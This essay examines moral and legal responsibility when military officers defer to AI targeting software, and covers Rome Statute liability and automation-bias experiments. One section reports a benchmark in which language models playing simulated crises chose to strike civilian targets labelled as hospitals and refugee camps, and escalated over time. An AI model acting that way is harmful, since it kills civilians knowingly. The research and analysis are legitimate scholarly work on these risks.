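All this assumes that she knows how accurate the machine is. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 5% of right answers makes things worse if the machine is right more than about 89% of the time, and better if it is right less often. Accuracy in testing may not carry over to the field. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of software that learns to recognise hostile behaviour in cities and then flags ordinary civilian behaviour in the countryside. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* describes a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. An officer who defers to such a system because it did well in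 tests may be deferring to a worse analyst than herself.

### Wrongful strikes and missed targets

Accuracy also weights every mistake equally, though killing a family is usually worse than letting a launcher drive away. Suppose the officer can refuse strikes but not add any, and let *a* now be the share of recommended strikes that are valid. If *a* is 95%, and she again catches 40% of the bad recommendations and refuses 5% of the good ones, then out of 1,000 recommended strikes she prevents 20 wrongful ones and blocks about 48 valid ones. Her review does more good than harm if a wrongful strike is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a blocked valid one.

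Many people would put the ratio higher than that, although a launcher that escapes may fire on a town the same evening. If a wrongful strike is more than 19 times as bad as a missed one, approving every recommendation is worse than never attacking. If it is more than about 30 times as bad, even the strikes she approves after review do more harm than good, and the army should not attack from this list at all.

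This makes the dilemma less severe. A person who is a worse analyst than the machine can still improve the outcome if she has only a veto and wrongful deaths count for more. But her vetoes have to be better than chance. If she refused valid and wrongful strikes equally often, her review would improve the outcome only above the ratio of 19, where it would be better not to attack at all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, tends to make her catch fewer errors. A veto also doesn't protect people whom a missed launcher later kills.

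Someone has to decide how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed one, and the software's record of identifying trucks doesn't help with that decision.

### What the machine is better at

The arithmetic works for questions with answers that people can check. Analysts can examine a wreck to see whether it was a launcher, and sometimes find out whether a building was empty, as the software predicted. A machine can therefore be measurably better than people at both identification and prediction.

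But a machine's record cannot justify deferring to it on proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. If an attack on a launcher is likely to kill four people in the next house, no later discovery will settle whether four was too many, so nobody can measure how often a machine gets such questions right. Filler makes the related point that software can estimate the physical damage to a religious site, but not what its loss would mean to the people who worship there.

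Armies do use numbers in these decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President if they expected a strike to kill 30 civilians (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). The threshold determined who had to make the decision, so a strike expected to kill 29 could still be unacceptable.

A machine's record can do even less to settle whether to show mercy. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss the "naked soldier" cases that Michael Walzer made famous, in which a soldier has an enemy in his sights who is bathing or enjoying the sun. Software that identifies the bather as an enemy combatant is correct, but a person might still decide not to shoot, perhaps without being able to state a rule that covers the case. Schwarz likewise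 argues that pity and forgiveness come from living among other people, and that no artificial component can supply them.

However, a person who defers on the facts may have little left to decide. If she accepts the software's estimate that no civilians are nearby, she has nothing to weigh against destroying the launcher. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) point out in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that in some battles every enemy tank or submarine in an area may be a legitimate target, so identifying one practically settles whether it may be attacked. Forecasts of enemy action can also leave little to decide. Filler worries that leaders will feel compelled to strike first when software gives a high probability of an imminent attack, whereas uncertainty might have held them back.

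### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark tested what language models do when they choose targets as well as analyse them. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model played 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, a single model controlled six unnamed nations for 14 turns. On every turn, it chose up to three actions for each nation from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes.

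Drinkall scored ten of the possible strikes. Five were on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power plant, which armies may sometimes lawfully attack. Each score was an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks, and the scores ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

All three models attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, although only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. The models also became more destructive as the crises went on, with expected deaths per scored strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region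 made little difference.

The benchmark cannot show that people would have chosen better, because Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Half of the listed actions were attacks, which may have encouraged violence, and the models were general-purpose products without military training. But the benchmark does show that being good at identifying targets does not make a system good at deciding what to destroy. The list labelled the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so any model that attacked it had not mistaken it for something else.

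A human reviewer would also be most useful against errors of this kind. Almost anyone would refuse a strike labelled "refugee camp", and would rarely refuse a valid strike by mistaking its target for a camp. Errors are difficult to catch when the software has labelled a camp as barracks.

### Answering for the decision to rely

One response to the dilemma is that the officer's real decision comes before the approval, in judging whether to use the machine, for which tasks and within what limits. People can make that judgement even when a system is opaque, meaning that its users cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs. Wood and Rebera, who discuss such systems, compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns to tell from small signs what the animal is about to do. They also argue that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never the responsibility, which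 has to pass to another person.

In their view, judgment is a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. A commander should normally avoid opaque systems, but should consider one if she would otherwise run out of judgment for the decisions that need it most. They imagine a commander who can handle the threats in front of her but could not also handle a second front or sabotage behind her lines. She might let a machine launch interceptors at incoming missiles so she can think about everything else.

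This resolves the dilemma for the commander, since she can accept the machine's answers while using her own judgment about when to accept them. It helps the officer who approves individual strikes less if someone else chose the software before she took the job. A single decision to rely on the software may also cover thousands of strikes. If that decision was reasonable, the commander is no more to blame for the errors than Himmelreich's commander is for taking a reasonable risk.

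She would be to blame for relying on a system she did not understand. Filler would allow commanders to delegate lethal action to a system only if they can explain when and why it is reliable. This standard is demanding because much of what a commander knows about a system's reliability comes from the people who built and tested it. A commander who is losing her judgment will also struggle to tell how much of it she has left. Wood and Rebera's partial answer is that superiors should withhold such systems from commanders who don't know their own limits.

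### Abdication, and the cost of refusing

Filler cites the political theorist Toni Erskine for the view that a leader who treats a machine's output as the final word has abdicated responsibility rather than delegated a task. Filler adds that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no better than ordering fire on an unverified report. Schwarz, following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, holds that a moral agent must see herself as one, know enough to act as one, and reach decisions by a process that is her own. A leader who simply accepts the machine's output falls short of these conditions, and speed, opaque software and people's tendency to trust computers make them harder to meet.

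But the process could consist of carefully choosing a rule instead of weighing the evidence about each truck. The officer could decide to accept the software's identification unless there is a clear sign of error. The rule is her own, and she can defend it and change it if the software begins to fail. She still lacks knowledge about the particular truck. Filler's comparison with an unverified report is also less damaging than it seems, because armies regularly fire based on reports from observers they know to be reliable. The important difference is that an observer, like Miller's analysts, is answerable for a careless report.

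Filler also recognises that a commander may prefer a familiar human process to a more precise, well-constrained AI tool because the human process feels morally safer. If that process kills more civilians, she has accepted avoidable deaths to protect her own conscience. Filler calls this another case of dirty hands, the philosophical term for leaders who do harm to prevent something worse and cannot escape the guilt. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, refusing the software would mean 100 more misidentifications. Filler still thinks a simple, predictable system can be preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands, but does not say how many extra mistakes that predictability would justify.

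The two halves of Filler's argument are consistent if the officer must keep only the decision to kill. She can accept the software's identification of the truck as a launcher and still decide, for her own reasons, whether to kill the people in it. But if a standing order requires her to destroy every launcher, she has nothing left to decide once she accepts the identification, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote the order. Filler agrees that as people become less able to intervene at the moment of attack, responsibility moves to those who write the rules of engagement and authorise the system.

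But Filler also treats command responsibility in the navy as absolute. A captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another loses her command. She is accountable for the collision, but not necessarily blameworthy.

### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke doubt that people will stay in charge for long. They expect many teams to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body, rather than the centaur. AI has advanced faster at mental tasks such as ranking targets than robots have at physical ones such as loading guns or clearing buildings, so it is often easier to replace the person who gives the instructions than the people who carry them out. In Amazon's warehouses, workers already follow instructions from software on what to fetch and where to find it.

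The argument comes close to Raz's account of authority. If software combines information from many sensors, a soldier who ignores its advice may endanger everyone around her, so ignoring it may be wrong. Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to eventually have the force of orders, first psychologically and then perhaps institutionally. They suspect this has already happened with the Phalanx gun, which defends ships, and with its land-based version, which defends against rockets and mortars. They count a team as a minotaur if the operator in the loop hardly ever contradicts the machine, even if the manual describes the operator as being in charge.

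Sparrow and Henschke see strong moral reasons for teams in which machines direct soldiers. Such teams could prevent soldiers from shooting their own side and help an army with a just cause to win. They also see two objections, that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to die and that it cannot justify its orders to them. But human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths for purposes the soldiers did not choose, so it is hard to say exactly what is worse about a machine doing so. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with it, and add that if machines may not give people orders, it is hard to see how machines could be allowed to kill people.

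If Sparrow and Henschke are right, armies will end the dilemma by making deference the norm. This would weaken the claim that the approver is responsible because she approves. People usually blame a subordinate less for following a reasonable instruction because they can hold the superior who gave it responsible. In a minotaur team, the instruction comes from software, so there is no superior to hold responsible in the same sense. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will eventually assign responsibility to a human higher up the chain of command. That person would be accountable because of their position, but this would not make them blameworthy.

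An army could avoid the outcome they forecast by treating the software's output only as advice and protecting officers who reject it for good reasons. But it would have to accept that some of those officers will be wrong and that people will die as a result.

### Skill that nobody practises

So far the officer's ability to catch errors has been treated as fixed, but it may depend on how often she uses it. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, draws on Aristotle's idea that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, and in time learn when and how to tell it. Vallor argues that soldiers similarly learn restraint and compassion by making moral decisions about force. If machines take over those decisions, soldiers may lose these skills, much as machinists lost theirs when automatic tools took over their work. Vallor calls this moral deskilling, and thinks it remains a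 serious risk even when a human supervises the machine and can intervene.

Deskilling would make the dilemma worse over time. Suppose the officer at first catches 40% of the software's errors and overturns 1% of its right answers, which raises accuracy from 0.95 to 0.9605. If lack of practice reduces the errors she catches to 10%, accuracy falls to 0.9455, which is lower than the software's accuracy alone. Deferring would then be the right policy, partly because her earlier deference had weakened her ability to catch errors.

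Vallor treats it as an empirical question whether a particular technology erodes moral skill. The answer depends partly on which skill the machine replaces. An officer who no longer compares trucks with photographs of launchers may lose a technical skill but have more time for moral questions, if her superiors let her use the time that way. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, accepts that technology could also improve people's moral skills, but argues that market and cultural forces do not currently favour this. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether deskilling is the right concept for autonomous weapons.

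If she needs practice, getting it on real targets raises a further problem, because her mistakes would kill people. Exercises avoid this, but they may not teach her what it is like to refuse a strike when her commander is waiting for it.

### Killing as routine

Arkin hoped that machines would prevent crimes of passion. Renic and Schwarz answer that many of the worst killings in history were calm and well organised. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's resistance to killing. Authorisation lets people feel that someone else has made the moral decision. Routine breaks the work into small tasks, leaving fewer moments to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem not to matter.

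Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Software can give killing authority without holding any rank, because people assume its judgement is better than theirs. Using it divides the work among programmers, analysts and operators, and reduces the people targeted to patterns of data. These claims also apply to an officer who approves a long list of recommendations, although she can still refuse, which the operator of an autonomous weapon may be unable to do.

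The historical evidence is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the machine. Renic and Schwarz's main cases include colonial wars, the Nazi camps, the American use of body counts in Vietnam and the US drone programme, and in all of them people chose the victims. They want to protect moral standards that they admit human soldiers constantly fall short of. Filler notes that drone crews, who watch distant targets on screen for long periods in high definition, often feel closer to them than critics expect and can suffer moral injury.

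But someone must decide what counts as a valid target before anyone can say that 95% of recommended strikes are valid. In Vietnam, American troops came to regard anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy, and pressure to report high body counts gave them a reason not to look more closely. Renic and Schwarz describe a similar widening of targets in the drone programme, which officials first justified as a way to kill confirmed, high-level terrorists, but which later killed many people of little importance. Software could identify the people in such a category almost perfectly. An officer who checked every recommendation against the official criteria would then find nothing to correct, because the mistake would be in the criteria.

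## Legal analysis: who can be held liable under existing law

Armies write their own criteria for what counts as a target, but those criteria must comply with the law of war, which places its duties on people. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) cites the US military's *Law of War Manual* for the point that an inanimate object cannot take on an obligation. If software recommends an attack that should not have happened, any liability falls on a person or a state.

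In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted the rule that human beings should "remain responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of its AI systems. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* applies this rule to violations of the law of war. But a department's policy cannot make anyone guilty of a crime. A conviction depends on a particular person's actions and state of mind, and an officer who trusted a good machine usually lacked a criminal state of mind.

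### The duties of those who plan or decide an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 contains the rule of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and the rule of proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

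Each rule depends on what people could know and do before the attack, not on how it turned out. "Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. So an officer can kill civilians without breaking any of these rules, while one who fails to verify a target breaks the duty to verify even if the target turns out to be a tank.

The United States and Israel never ratified the Protocol, so it does not bind them as a treaty. But distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions are also customary law, which binds all states, and the American manual has a chapter on the same duties. Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, but Scharf and Bazzy (2026) conclude in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that this article does not bind Israel and that no customary rule imposes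 the same duty.

Breaking one of these rules is not automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. It does not list failure to verify a target as a crime.

### The officer who approved the strike

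Suppose software marks a truck as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. Of the strikes it has recommended before, 19 in 20 were on valid targets. An officer studies the picture for a minute, sees a long frame on the truck bed that could be launch rails, and approves the strike. The frame is the mast of a well-drilling rig. The missile kills the rig's crew of three and a family of four in the next house, which the software had reported as empty.

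The officer ordered an attack that struck civilians, so the physical part of the crime is present. The mental part is harder to establish because Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. Under the definition Scharf and Bazzy quote, a person has knowledge if she is aware of the relevant facts, or aware that a result will follow "in the ordinary course of events". The officer intended to hit the truck, but she thought it was a launcher. She did not know she was attacking civilians, and she did not expect anyone to be in the house.

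The software's reliability makes her harder to convict. Prosecutors can rarely prove directly what a defendant believed, so they infer it from circumstances, such as ignored warnings or children in plain view. If she had approved the strike on a hunch, they could argue that she never believed the truck was a launcher. A recommendation from a system with a good record is evidence that she did believe it.

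An officer who approves many strikes can be practically certain that some of them will kill civilians, but she would be on trial for a particular attack, and she did not know that this one was wrongful. If one recommended strike in 20 is wrongful, and the errors are independent, an officer who approves 100 strikes has a better than 99% chance of approving at least one wrongful strike. If a prosecutor could convict her because she was certain about the total, anyone who commanded a long air campaign would be a war criminal, with or without AI, since some strikes in any long campaign hit the wrong people.

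Scharf and Bazzy think the case would depend on whether she made a reasonable mistake of fact in relying on the software. She would be harder to convict under Heller's view in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller argues that a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, lacks the mental element even if the belief was grossly negligent. This view fits the Rome Statute better, because Article 32 excuses any mistake of fact that negates the mental element, even an unreasonable one. A court would, however, be less likely to believe that an absurd mistake was honest.

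The ICC might never hear the case, since it can try soldiers from non-member states such as the United States only in limited circumstances, for instance when the strike takes place in a member state. The officer's own military could try her for a lesser offence, such as neglect of duty, for which carelessness may be enough, but that charge would also fail if she was not careless.

### What recklessness would change

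Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Heller notes that it is sometimes enough for a war crime under customary law, although the Rome Statute generally demands more. A court that accepted recklessness would need proof that the officer knew the truck might be civilian and went ahead without a good enough reason, but not that she knew it was civilian.

Heller thinks an honest mistake defeats this charge as well. That is right if she had no doubts, but people can honestly believe something and still know they may be wrong. If the screen showed "95%" next to the truck, she could hardly deny that she was aware of a risk. The question would then be whether the risk was justified.

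Accurate software helps her here too, but only up to a point. If she would have been wrong three times as often on her own, ignoring the software would have been the greater risk. But she could also have asked for another picture from a different angle, or waited to see what the crew did. A 5% chance of killing civilians might be unjustified if the truck was parked and threatened nobody, however much better the software is than she is, but it might well be justified if the truck seemed about to fire on a town.

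The charge is stronger if she had a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, such as having read a report that the software mistook another drilling rig for a launcher a month earlier. Heller says that someone who keeps using an autonomous weapon after it has acted unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance, and the same would apply to her. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) likewise write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that choosing targets from information known to be out of date is arguably reckless and not a genuine accident.

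Scharf and Bazzy still expect recklessness to be hard to prove. Armies adopt these systems partly to reduce human error, so following the systems' advice tends to look prudent. Scharf and Bazzy also worry that fault-based liability discourages people from learning how the systems work. An officer who has studied the software's failures is easier to convict than one who hasn't, because she knows more about the risks she is taking.

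### The commander

A colonel who runs the targeting cell can be criminally liable, under command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable if he knew or "should have known" about the crimes. This is a negligence standard, much easier to meet than the one in Article 30. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

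The lower standard makes command responsibility attractive to people who want to close the responsibility gap. The colonel may not have known that the software confused drilling rigs with launchers, but perhaps he should have. However, he can be liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. The officer did not, because she lacked the mental element, and neither did the software, because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. So the officer's lack of the mental element also protects the colonel, even though his own is easier to prove.

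Spadaro explains why the software cannot count as a subordinate. A superior must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities. In the trial of the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges listed signs of such control, including the power to give orders and to promote, remove or discipline members of the force. The colonel can switch the software off but cannot discipline it or send it for trial.

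As Spadaro reports it, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that an autonomous weapon can be treated like a subordinate, because a commander can withdraw it or restrict it to an area much as he can with troops. It also argues that he can be liable once the weapon has carried out the physical part of a crime, just as some lawyers would hold him liable for failing to stop a soldier who has an excuse such as mental incapacity. Spadaro replies that commanders withdraw and restrict all their weapons, yet nobody calls the others subordinates, and that a machine always lacks the guilty mind that a human soldier lacks only in exceptional cases.

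Spadaro's position is stronger under existing law, and Heller notes that nearly all scholars agree that command responsibility does not apply between a person and a machine. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to recognise "digital subordinates", and Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the theory of command responsibility will have to shift. Neither change would be necessary if the doctrine already covered a commander's relationship to a machine.

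Command responsibility still applies when a human user commits a crime. Suppose the officer had seen that the truck was a drilling rig and approved the strike anyway to meet her quota. If the colonel knew or should have known that his staff were doing this, and did nothing, he could be liable. Prosecutors might not need to identify her. Heller cites the case of Naser Orić, in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that showing the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control can be enough.

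In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) find that extending the doctrine to machines is sound in theory. Commanders already answer for subordinates who make their own decisions, and they are held responsible so that they supervise properly, which is just as important with software.

Oimann and Salatino are more worried about what happens in practice. When a human pilot commits a war crime, the pilot is responsible for the killing and the commander may be too. If a machine replaces the pilot, the commander is responsible for choosing to use it, but they argue that the pilot's share of responsibility for the outcome never fully passes to the commander. They also warn that calling the machine a subordinate could help commanders shift the blame onto it. They acknowledge that Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp see no reason to use the blame a human would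 have deserved as the benchmark. That objection is persuasive for criminal law, since a court judges what the colonel did rather than dividing up a fixed amount of guilt.

The case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita shows the danger of stretching the doctrine too far. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced him to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although the prosecution presented no evidence that he had ordered or known about them. Yamashita said that his communications and chain of command had broken down. Oimann and Salatino point out that the verdict was controversial because it was so doubtful that he met the usual requirements for blame. A court that convicted the colonel for a rare error in well-tested software would face the same objection.

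### The developer

An engineer who built the software might know more about its weaknesses than anyone in the targeting cell. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested the weapon did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there is no gap in liability.

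If the officer is innocent, it is unclear whose crime the programmer aided. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who delivers flawed software normally hopes it will work. A prosecutor could instead argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent person, which the Statute allows, but would have to prove that the programmer intended the attack on the policemen or knew it would happen. Knowing that the software sometimes confuses uniforms is only knowledge of a risk, so this case also depends on whether recklessness is enough.

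Scharf and Bazzy rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the ICC convicted in 2014 as an accessory to crimes during an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga provided weapons and support but did not carry out the crimes himself. The judges found that he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group that did. Scharf and Bazzy argue that courts could take a similar approach to developers and procurement officers who knowingly contribute to systems with a substantial risk of unlawful harm.

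But Katanga helped a group that was committing crimes together. In the drilling rig example, the developer helped an army that was trying to destroy a rocket launcher. The comparison would be much closer if the army were deliberately attacking civilians and the developer kept supplying the software after finding out.

Liability can also be hard to prove. Scharf and Bazzy note that if the software has changed since the strike, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked then. Heller is more optimistic because digital systems can keep detailed logs. An army could preserve the software version and data used in each strike, but those records could be used as evidence against it.

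### The state

Holding the state responsible is easier in principle. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes compensation if they break the law of war. Spadaro distinguishes this responsibility from the criminal responsibility of individuals, which the statutes of international courts cover. In general, nobody has to prove that the state had a guilty mind, and it cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software its forces chose to use.

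Someone still has to show that the state broke a rule. Whether it did depends largely on what its people knew and could have checked, which raises some of the same difficulties as the criminal case. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that truly accidental harm to civilians does not violate the law of war. If the army tested the software properly and the officer did everything feasible to verify the target, the state may not have broken any rule by killing seven people.

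However, a claim against a state can combine what different people knew. Suppose an analyst reported two years ago that the software confused drilling rigs with launchers, a manager filed the report, and the officer never saw it. It might be impossible to convict any of the three of a war crime. But the state had the information and failed to use it, so it can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey make a similar argument about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Intelligence staff reportedly knew before the strike that parts of the target database were out of date.

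A claim against a state is hard to enforce. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and foreign families can rarely sue in national courts over military operations. If a claim succeeds, it can give the family compensation and an official acknowledgement of wrongdoing. A successful claim makes the state accountable, but it does not establish that any particular person deserves blame.

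### Does human warfare already have the same gap?

There may therefore be nobody to convict for the deaths of the drilling crew and the family. Heller accepts that such gaps will occur with autonomous weapons, but denies that this is a reason to ban the weapons, because the same gaps occur when people fight without AI. A bombardier is not a war criminal if an unexpected wind carries bombs into a civilian area. A soldier who fires a missile at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby is not a war criminal either if dozens more arrive while the missile is in flight. A drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, genuinely believing they are Taliban fighters, also lacks the mental element.

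Heller argues that human soldiers already make errors no one can be punished for, so the accountability gap counts against the machines only if they make such errors more often. Heller also thinks critics dwell on the limits of the technology and overlook how badly people make decisions when they are tired, afraid or under pressure.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existence of a gap does not justify accepting or widening it. The gap exists partly because the law mainly criminalises intended harm and governments have lacked the will to address unintended harm. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The person who estimated the casualties felt pressure from the commander, the commander trusted the estimate, and both can blame the intelligence. Adding software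 involves more people who can make similar excuses.

Heller and Bo can both be right, because the number of errors that go unpunished can fall while the proportion rises. Suppose an officer working alone would approve 150 wrongful strikes out of 1,000, and ten of those would be reckless enough to punish. With the software she approves 50, none of them punishable, because each time she had good reason to trust it. The number of wrongful strikes that nobody can be punished for falls from 140 to 50, but the proportion rises from 93% to 100%. Most people would still prefer the software, since it prevents 100 wrongful strikes, even though ten possible convictions are lost. Bo's argument is a good reason to improve accountability for the remaining 50, but not to give up the software.

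Bo also objects that comparing humans with machines misdescribes how armies use AI. People label the training data and choose what the software should look for, and the software then influences what other people notice and decide. In the example, the software marked the truck, perhaps because its training data included too few drilling rigs. The officer may have seen launch rails partly because the software's marking led her to expect a launcher. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or mechanical. Bo adds that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

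This is a strong objection to comparing a soldier with a robot. But an army can still compare a targeting cell that uses software with one that does not, counting the wrongful strikes by each without deciding who or what caused them. That comparison would need records that armies may not keep, so Heller's claim that machines will eventually do better is still a forecast when applied to teams of people and software.

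Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people for failing to supervise AI, and towards mental elements based on risk, though nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting when Bo wrote. These changes would make it easier to convict an officer who approved strikes without looking at the screen, but would make less difference to one who looked carefully, could not see the error, and had good reason to trust the software.

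### Can a faster machine lower the standard?

The law of war often judges conduct by what a "reasonable commander" would have done with the information available at the time. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI could lower this standard. Software produces more targets and leaves less time for each. Once armies get used to that pace, checks that would slow it down no longer seem feasible. The errors those checks would have caught then begin to look like reasonable mistakes, so the harm they cause becomes easier to excuse.

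This would matter most for claims against states, because those claims depend on what was feasible and reasonable. It would matter less for the officer's own liability for a war crime, since an honest mistake can already protect her even if it was unreasonable.

The standard might slip as the pace of targeting rises. Suppose a proper second look at a target takes one person ten minutes. One person can then check six targets an hour, but checking 1,000 an hour, the pace that some American army leaders hope for, would take 167 people. An officer in a cell of 20 could truthfully say that she had no time for a second look. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini similarly argue that time pressure, cognitive limits and opaque software can combine to marginalise the person who formally makes the decision.

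But she had no time because someone chose to process 1,000 targets an hour with 20 people. Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, so a court could examine whether the planners left enough time to verify each target. Much would depend on the target. If a launcher is about to fire, there may be only a minute to check it, however many staff there are. If the target is a warehouse that will still be there the next day, a long target list is a poor reason for not verifying it.

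A usual practice can also be unreasonable. If every cell in an army approved strikes without opening the pictures, they could all be acting unreasonably. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, holds that the reasonable commander test still applies to AI-assisted targeting, and Woodcock and Dorsey themselves say that a faster pace does not release armed forces from their duties. They claim that the interpretation of those duties may change, but they cite no judgment in which a court accepted a machine's speed as an excuse.

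Software could even raise the standard. If it can compare a truck with last week's pictures in a second, that comparison is feasible. A commander who has the software but skips the check therefore has less excuse than one who never had it. The standard is more likely to fall if armies use all the time they save to attack more targets.

Woodcock and Dorsey's concern is still realistic, because the standard could change in practice without any court approving it. Armed forces usually investigate their own strikes first, and few cases reach a judge. The people judging whether an officer acted reasonably will often be other officers and legal advisers who work at the same pace.

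## Experiments: do people keep reasoning when the machine is usually right?

Both the philosophical and the legal arguments depend on how the officer behaves when software gives her an answer. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how people respond to such advice, but mostly with civilians and mostly with machines that are often wrong.

Experimenters use machines that are often wrong because they can see whether people catch errors only if the machine makes some. If each participant judges ten targets with software that is right 95% of the time, there will be, on average, only one mistake for every two participants. So experimenters plant wrong answers, often in half of the trials, and don't tell the participants. The results show how far people trust a machine they have just started using, but not what they do after six months in which it has nearly always been right.

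### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

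When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. They reversed their decision on whether to kill about as often. In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its answer in a text box.

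Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes. But nobody had told them that its answers were random. Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and in both experiments average confidence in first answers was only about 55%. Anyone who believed that the robot was the better analyst had good reason to switch. Participants also kept some judgment of their own. Those who kept their first answers had been more confident in them to begin with, and people were less willing to abandon a civilian identification than an enemy one.

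Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. An officer can usually look at a picture again, but these participants could only compare the robot's answer with a fading memory. The experiment is therefore most relevant to officers who have no way to check the machine's answer, who also have the best excuse for deferring to it.

### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

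In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), participants could check the advice against what they saw. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time. This rate includes trials in which the advice agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable to the much higher rate in the drone simulations.

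People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge are better balanced. However, the advice could be right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The average participant also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many participants gave up little judgment of their own when they followed the advice.

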